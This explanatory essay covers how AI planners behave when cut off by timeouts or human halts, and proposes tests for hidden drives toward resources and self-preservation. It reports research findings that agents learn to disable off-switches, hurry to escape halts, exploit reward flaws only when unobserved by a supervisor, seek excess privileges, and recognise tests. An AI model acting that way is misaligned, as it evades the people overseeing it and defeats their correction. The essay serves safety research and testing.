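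The document also distinguishes instrumental goals from terminalized drives, though it uses different terms. A model may consider self-preservation, avoiding shutdown or gathering computing power, data and credentials only when this is strictly instrumental to following its instructions. These aims must "never be pursued as ends in themselves". If two of the highest-level rules conflict, the model should default to inaction.

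According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI doesn't want its models to set out on their own initiative to benefit humanity, even though that is the company's aim. This may help limit instrumental drives, because an agent with such a broad aim would nearly always have further use for resources and continued operation.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the rules on scope and on other objectives to September 2025. The company has revised the document several times since, most recently in August 2026. The notes list no later changes to these rules, but they mention small edits without describing them.

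A written rule isn't evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect its written rules. Models can also break rules they recognize. In PropensityBench, models nearly always recognized that a tool was forbidden, yet used it in almost half of the scenarios under pressure.

A model has to learn to follow such a rule, so whether it obeys at a cut-off depends on its training, as with any other learned response. The rule operates outside the network only if a separate program enforces it. OpenAI suggests recording each scope in a form with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. A program could check these limits without relying on the model's judgment.

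### Will the planner hurry to escape a halt?

Even with a neutral default, if cut-offs reduce the planner's reward, it may learn to avoid them, possibly in ways its designers don't want.

Langlois and Everitt study this with an extension of the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. The standard model has states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the agent's chosen action always takes effect. In a *modified-action Markov decision process*, something may override the agent's choice. The model therefore adds a function P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action *a* takes effect in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. For a timeout default D, it could be

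P_A(a | π, s) = (1 − c(s)) π(a | s) + c(s) D(a | s)

where c(s) is the chance of a cut-off in that state. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the model to make clear that the agent sees the state but not whether an override is coming. The agent can still learn how often overrides happen.

Suppose the server agent can either think carefully about which servers to release, for a reward of 10 if it finishes, or hurry and keep them all, for a reward of 6. Hurrying always finishes in time, but careful thinking times out in half of all cases, and the agent then defaults to a halt with a reward of 0.

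Whether the agent learns to hurry depends on how it updates its stored values. After each step, two common methods move the stored value of the last action toward different targets:

Q-learning: r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually followed

Both targets add the reward *r* to a discounted value for the next state s′. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available there, even if something forces the agent to take another. If we leave out the discount, Q-learning gives careful thinking a value of 10, because finishing is the best next step. Sarsa gives careful thinking a value of 5, because it averages over what happened next, finishing half the time and halting the other half. The Q-learning agent therefore thinks carefully, while the Sarsa agent hurries to escape the halt and ends up with three idle servers, although it has no drive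 to collect them.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a similar problem with a warehouse robot. The robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. But when it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions give the robot an unintended incentive to stay indoors.

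"Safely Interruptible Agents" calls an agent safely interruptible if it still learns, despite repeated interruptions, to act as though it would never be interrupted again. The paper proves that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions and that Sarsa doesn't. Sarsa gains it with a small change, so that after an interruption the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption forced on it. In the server example, this restores the value of careful thinking to 10.

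The proof requires some interruptions to fail while the agent is learning. If a cut-off always came in a certain situation, the planner could never find out what it would have achieved there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent ignore a share of interruptions, which shrinks toward zero over time. One schedule that meets their conditions allows a share as high as 1/log *t* after *t* steps, or about 7 percent after a million steps. In a simulator, designers can easily let the planner finish in 7 percent of the cases where it would otherwise time out. A real robot that ignored 7 percent of its stop commands would be much more worrying.

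### Deadlines and stop buttons

Langlois and Everitt tested four learning methods in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled its off-switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but this made many of its later moves random and the goal harder to reach. One of the methods, evolution strategies, tries out variations of a whole policy and favors those that earn more reward.

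| Learning method | Disables the off-switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, updated with the agent's own choice | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, updated with the action that followed | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No method produced an agent that both leaves its off-switch alone and learns to avoid damaging itself. An agent that ignores overrides leaves the off-switch alone but doesn't learn to avoid damage, while an agent that takes overrides into account learns to avoid damage but interferes with its off-switch.

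A timeout can resemble a physical deadline or a halt imposed by a person. If a car has one second before it hits something, the planner should learn to decide within that second. If a person imposes a halt to keep the agent under control, the planner shouldn't learn to get around it. The Q-learning agent in the server example earns 5 on average because it ignores the clock, and it would earn 6 by hurrying.

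Designers can sometimes treat the two cases differently. Langlois and Everitt note that the same algorithm can behave correctly in both grid worlds if the designers choose which interventions count as overrides and which as part of the environment. For a timeout, real deadlines would be part of the environment and halts imposed by people would be overrides. Designers can't make this choice for every kind of override, and it would be hard to make for a single token limit that exists partly to save money and partly to keep the agent under control.

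The default itself can also make hurrying less attractive. If the default earns D instead of nothing, perhaps because it saves the unfinished work, careful thinking is worth 5 + D/2 to the Sarsa agent, so the agent stops hurrying once D is above 2. If D is above 10, the agent does better by stalling until time runs out. This could happen if designers penalized the planner for renting servers but let the default rent them without penalty, because the agent could then get its servers by running out of time.

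Armstrong earlier proposed giving the agent extra reward after each interruption to compensate it. An extra reward of 10 for every halt would leave the server agent with no reason to hurry or to stall. But setting the right amount requires knowing how much reward the agent would have received without the halt, and too large an amount would teach it to seek interruptions.

Most time and token limits are also known in advance, which raises a problem that Orseau and Armstrong leave open. If an agent knows it will be switched off at two every morning, it should accept this but also prepare its tasks for the interruption. A safely interruptible agent learns to act as though no interruption were coming, so it would have no reason to save its work. They suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution. For a timeout default, a separate program could save the work at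 regular intervals, so the planner wouldn't need to learn to.

The guarantees may not carry over to language models. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa concern agents that keep a table of values for a limited number of states and try every action repeatedly. Even in the off-switch grid world, some runs of the modified Sarsa alternated between strategies, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to unstable training. Developers usually use policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly according to the reward it earns, to train language models to reason. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. If a cut-off lowers the reward for a long chain of reasoning, training will probably make long reasoning less common, which could teach a model to hurry.

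Scoring the default separately could let an agent get around the rules in a different way. In another experiment by Langlois and Everitt, an agent could do a task in simulation or for real, and either version let it exploit a flaw in the reward for an extra point. If the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first ran its policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task, with a 3-point penalty. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced an agent that did the task without exploiting the flaw in simulation but exploited it in the real task.

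A default trained to maximize reward could learn the same trick if it can tell scored cut-offs from real ones. It might leave idle servers alone when it would be penalized for renting them needlessly, and rent them when it wouldn't. To prevent this, designers would have to make the two kinds of cut-off look alike to the agent. The Q-learning agent in the same experiment exploited the flaw in both places, so the supervisor caught it every time. Langlois and Everitt argue that this may be the better result despite the lower reward, because it makes the flaw obvious to the people in charge.

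## How can a default be tested for hidden drives?

A default that scores well in training may still carry a drive that shows only in situations the training didn't cover. Designers could look for one with a separate test before they rely on the agent. Researchers have already used most of the parts that such a test needs, though for other purposes. Putting them together as follows is a proposal:

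1. Give the agent tasks where a resource, staying on or keeping options open is useless or harmful, and matched tasks where it is useful.
2. Stop the agent's deliberation at several points, from none at all to full deliberation.
3. Record how often the agent acquires the resource, keeps itself running or delays.
4. Compare these rates with those of the same agent after full deliberation, a fixed no-op and random choice.
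5. Repeat the test with an unfamiliar form of the resource, to tell a drive from a habit.

### Making the resource useless

Testers can easily make charging useless for the delivery robot by giving it a full battery, a close destination and no more jobs that day. The matched task is identical except that the battery is nearly flat. If the robot charges equally often in both tasks, it may be ignoring its battery gauge. The testers would then need to check whether the gauge affects any of its other decisions.

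To test for a drive to stay operable, the testers could tell the robot to switch off after its last delivery and see whether it stays on even though this lowers its reward. In the matched task, another parcel is due, so the robot has a reason to stay on. To test for a drive to keep options open, they could see whether the robot waits at a junction after learning which corridor to take. In the matched task, the robot is about to receive its destination by radio, so waiting is sensible.

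For a language model, it is harder to be sure that a resource is useless. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 tasks with six tools each, three of which gave the agent more access than it needed. Two judge models and human reviewers checked that every tool could complete the task alone. Among the eleven models tested, Qwen3-8B used a high-access tool in 64.9 percent of tasks, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10 percent.

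Many of these choices came after the experimenters had made a low-access tool fail temporarily. GPT-5.2 chose a high-access tool first in only 5 tasks, after trying one low-access tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. An agent without a drive for access might also switch because it expects the other tools to be more reliable. A test for drives should therefore leave out such failures or count first choices separately.

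*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) compared tasks where a shortcut was useful with tasks where it wasn't. In one task, an agent had to keep a cloud service within its budget and could take credits from another team. When agents had permission to use the shortcuts, they used them in about 8 percent of trials where the shortcut helped with the task and about 0.5 percent where it didn't. This suggests that they mostly used shortcuts as a means, rather than for their own sake as they would with a terminalized drive. The researchers caution that behavior alone doesn't reveal a model's motives. They also did not cut off the models' reasoning.

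The tasks should also be uneventful. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation that both used striking situations, such as an imminent shutdown. It concludes that their results can't yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns that the scenarios trigger.

### Checking that the test works

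A test's failure to find a hidden drive is informative only if the test would have detected one that was present. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, had seven models administer a Linux computer and looked for actions that gained more access or resources than the task required. To check their method, they explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and resist termination. The judge model flagged all 40 of these runs.

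For a timeout default, the testers could build a robot with a known fault, such as the one with the inflated cached value for its charger. The test should find needless charging when the robot's planner looks two or three steps ahead and none when it looks four steps ahead.

Azarm and colleagues also show why testers should examine individual cases. Across 2,800 ordinary tasks, the judge flagged 51 for power-seeking, but human reviewers rejected 11. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest corrected rate, at 5.56 percent. It often finished a task and began the next one on a visible list before anyone had assigned it, sometimes inventing the requirements. The researchers attribute some of its flagged behavior to confusion about what it had been assigned.

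Testers can avoid some judging errors by recording what the agent holds and does. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used programs to check the computer's state and scored task completion separately from use of the shortcut. For the robot, a log of its position, battery level and deliveries would be enough.

### Stopping at several points

A drive test can stop a planner at different search depths. For a language model, it could cut reasoning at fixed shares of its natural length, as Ri and colleagues did. The test should include a condition with no reasoning, because partial reasoning is sometimes worse than none. In *Broken Chains* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 53 percent of problems correctly without reasoning, but only 17 percent when its reasoning stopped at half the usual token budget.

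Early stops harm other models' performance less. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports that nearly half of the originally correct solutions stayed correct when only the first quarter of the reasoning was kept, and that some wrong answers became right. If a model's skill can rise and fall as it reasons, its tendency to take resources might too, so comparing one early cut-off with full deliberation could miss such changes.

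The cut-offs should come without warning, so that the agent isn't also responding to the pressure of a deadline.

### The measure and an invented example

Let N(b) be the share of tasks in which the agent acquires a useless resource after deliberation budget b. The basic measure of what the cut-off adds is

D(b) = N(b) − N(full)

A positive D means needless acquisition is more common at the cut-off than after full deliberation. A hurried agent may also make more mistakes of every kind, so the test needs a control action that gains nothing, such as a trip to a copier that is as near as the charger and that the robot visited as often in training.

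The numbers in this table are invented. At each decision, the robot can wait or go to its destination, the charger or the copier. Its battery is full.

| Agent | Charger, at cut-off | Charger, full deliberation | D | Copier, at cut-off | Copier, full deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive released by the cut-off | 40% | 2% | 38 points | 5% | 1% |
| Drive in both conditions | 40% | 38% | 2 points | 5% | 4% |
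| Merely incompetent when hurried | 25% | 2% | 23 points | 25% | 2% |
| Random choice | 25% | 25% | 0 points | 25% | 25% |
| Fixed no-op | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0% | 0% |

On D alone, the incompetent robot looks much worse than the robot that goes to its charger whether or not it has time to think. Subtracting the copier trips corrects this. At the cut-off, both robots with a drive go to the charger 35 points more often than to the copier, while the incompetent robot goes to each equally often. After full deliberation, the gap is still 34 points for the robot that goes to its charger either way, so the cut-off has almost no effect on its drive. The gap is only 1 point for the other robot with a drive, so the cut-off releases that robot's drive.

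The fixed no-op never charges needlessly, but it also never charges when the battery is flat, so the testers also need results from the matched tasks.

As with outcome devaluation, these results can't show whether a habit or a drive is responsible. To help tell them apart, the testers could move the charger, then replace it with a new kind of battery that the robot has learned to use on a few separate jobs. They could also add lockers that look like chargers but supply no power. If the robot made needless trips to the batteries but not to the lockers, that would suggest something like a drive toward energy.

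### Answers that never arrive

A language model may run out of tokens before it states an action, and a program may then record a no-op. If testers count these no-ops as decisions to leave the resource alone, they will underestimate the drive. Suppose a model takes a useless server in 40 percent of the trials where it answers, but gives no answer in 80 percent of all trials. The recorded rate is then only 8 percent. If the rate after full deliberation is 38 percent, D is −30 points, which wrongly suggests that the cut-off removed the drive rather than hid it.

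Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran into this kind of silent truncation in *Same question, different history*, a study of disputed inventions. They asked eleven models questions such as who invented the radio. With its reasoning switched on, the model glm-5.1 gave a complete answer in only about 23 percent of cases, because it often used up its tokens first. Another model, minimax-m2.7, gave a complete answer in about 80 percent.

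After Guey and colleagues switched off reasoning in both models and gave minimax-m2.7 more tokens, the rates of complete answers rose to about 95 and 99 percent. They advise briefly checking each model's completion rate before a large study. A drive test needs this check at every budget, but it can't use the same remedy, because switching off reasoning would remove what the test varies.

Testers can't just discard the incomplete answers either. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B school math problems with a single token limit for the reasoning and the answer together. At 256 tokens, 98.6 percent of responses hit the limit. At 512 tokens, 37.4 percent finished on their own, and 99.0 percent of these were correct, compared with 31.8 percent of the rest. The finished responses probably came mostly from easier problems. If a model similarly finishes early on tasks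 where another server is obviously unnecessary, discarding the incomplete answers will make the default look safer than it is.

Nie and colleagues suggest separate token limits for reasoning and answering. When the reasoning reaches its limit, the program passes the unfinished reasoning to the same model, with thinking switched off, for an answer. In a drive test, the model should choose its answer from a short list of actions, because a model with room to write may continue reasoning inside its answer. Testers should also record missing answers as a separate category.

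A complete answer can still hide a drive if the model no longer has the skill to act on it. Suppose the robot's rate of needless charging falls from 40 percent after full deliberation to 10 percent at the cut-off. If it still charges in 90 percent of the matched tasks where it needs to, its drive has probably weakened. If its charging rate in those matched tasks has fallen to 20 percent, it may have mostly lost the ability to find the charger.

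The same problem can make an agent look safe in an ordinary benchmark. Azarm and colleagues' judge model found no power-seeking overall by Grok 4 Fast, but Grok tended to give up on difficult tasks after four or five turns and completed at most 43 percent of its tasks in any condition. Across all the models, power-seeking was much more common in tasks that took many turns, so stopping early may partly explain Grok's result.

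### How many trials

If testers see no needless acquisition in 300 independent trials, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 percent, because at a rate of 1 percent the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. When testers see none, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a limit of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials.

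A rate below 1 percent may still matter. If an agent acquires something it doesn't need at 0.5 percent of cut-offs, a test of 300 trials has a 22 percent chance of missing the behavior, but the agent would do it about 50 times in 10,000 cut-offs.

Measuring a change takes more trials than setting an upper limit. Suppose needless acquisition rises from 2 percent of trials after full deliberation to 4 percent at the cut-off. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5 percent significance level, testers would need about 1,140 independent trials in each condition.

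Repeating one task 300 times doesn't give 300 independent trials of the agent's behavior in general. Azarm and colleagues gave their models ten tasks in a row in each conversation, so an early decision could affect later ones. If Grok 4 Fast's 400 tasks were independent, a count of zero would put the rate of power-seeking below about 0.75 percent of tasks. If only the 40 conversations were independent, the same count would show only that power-seeking occurred in less than about 7 percent of conversations.

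Even independent trials can miss a rare situation. Suppose the robot goes to its charger whenever a cut-off comes while one corridor is blocked and another robot is charging, a combination that occurs on one job in 5,000. A sample of 300 ordinary jobs has only about a 6 percent chance of including such a job. In the study by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, three of the seven tasks accounted for 84.9 percent of the cases of instrumental behavior, so a test without those three would have missed most of them.

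*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about direct testing in general. Its method searches for prompts that trigger rare behavior, then estimates how common the behavior would be among typical prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead estimates how likely each prompt in a sample is to produce the behavior, and uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast what would happen with many more prompts. Testers could adapt either method to search for dangerous cut-offs, but neither is guaranteed to find them all.

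### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from ordinary use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 76 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model.

Reading a model's reasoning reveals only some of its awareness of being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear mentions of a test in 11 of 1,680 transcripts. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic reported such mentions in roughly 9 percent of transcripts from one evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. Li and colleagues point out that these counts are a lower bound, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. An early cut-off worsens the undercount because the model has less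 room to mention the test.

A model that recognizes the test could also produce a false result on the main measure. Suppose it needs several paragraphs of reasoning to work out that it is being tested, and then leaves the useless server alone for that reason. If it is cut off early, it hasn't worked this out, so it takes the server. D will be positive, and the testers may conclude that deliberation restrains the drive. In ordinary use there would be no test to recognize, so the model might take the server even after full deliberation.

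Researchers disagree about how much recognizing a test affects a model's behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Schoen and colleagues, who found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly, and Knecht and colleagues, who found that similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Testers could make tasks more realistic by taking records of real jobs and changing only whether the resource is useful. If D shrinks as the tasks become more realistic, and full deliberation no longer prevents the needless choice, recognition probably caused some of the original difference.

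### Looking inside the agent

If behavior suggests a drive, inspecting the network could help find its source. For an agent with a critic, testers can change one part of what the agent observes and see how the critic's value estimate changes. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) did this in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* with an agent trained on *Crafter*, a simplified two-dimensional version of *Minecraft*. They replaced visible water with grass while varying the agent's health and internal water level. In 82 percent of 9,473 situations, the presence of water added most to the estimate when both levels were low. The corresponding figure for food was 83 percent.

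This critic's values mostly depend on need, as they should if a resource is only a means. But a critic could pass this comparison by valuing water more when the agent was short of it, even if it overvalued water at other times. For the delivery robot, the testers should check that a charger adds almost nothing to the estimate when the battery is full and no jobs remain.

Two other results from *Crafter* are a reason not to assume that training produces the usual drives. The critic generally gave lower estimates when the agent carried more items, apparently because a full inventory meant few rewards were left to collect. The agent also ended 69 percent of its games by walking into lava, which stopped the game without the small penalties for losing health. It stopped doing this when Naderi and colleagues added a penalty for dying. They studied one agent in one game, but its training had clearly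 not given it a general drive to keep operating.

Many language models have no separate critic, so researchers use a probe, a simple model trained to predict something from the network's internal activity. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, trained probes to predict the relative value of actions in three models that navigated a grid or shopped on a simulated website. In the grid, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one in 34 to 58 percent of situations. The reverse happened in less than 2 percent.

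Even if a probe finds that a model assigns high value to an unneeded server, that value may have little effect on what the model does. Changing the activity along the direction the probe had found had limited and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. Changing it based on how activity naturally differs between better and worse actions influenced their choices more consistently. In a drive test, researchers could use this second method to lower the apparent value of a useless server at the cut-off. If the model then takes that server less often, but still rents servers when it needs them and makes other mistakes as often as before, that would be evidence that the value contributes to the choice.

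A probe that finds nothing is weak evidence that there is no drive. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) looked for signals of likely success in robot policies that act on images and written instructions. It found very little in one policy, Pi0, and much more in its close relative Pi0.5. One possible explanation is that a network specialized for producing actions loses this information. A robot with such a network could learn to go to its charger without storing an estimate of the charger's value that a probe could find.
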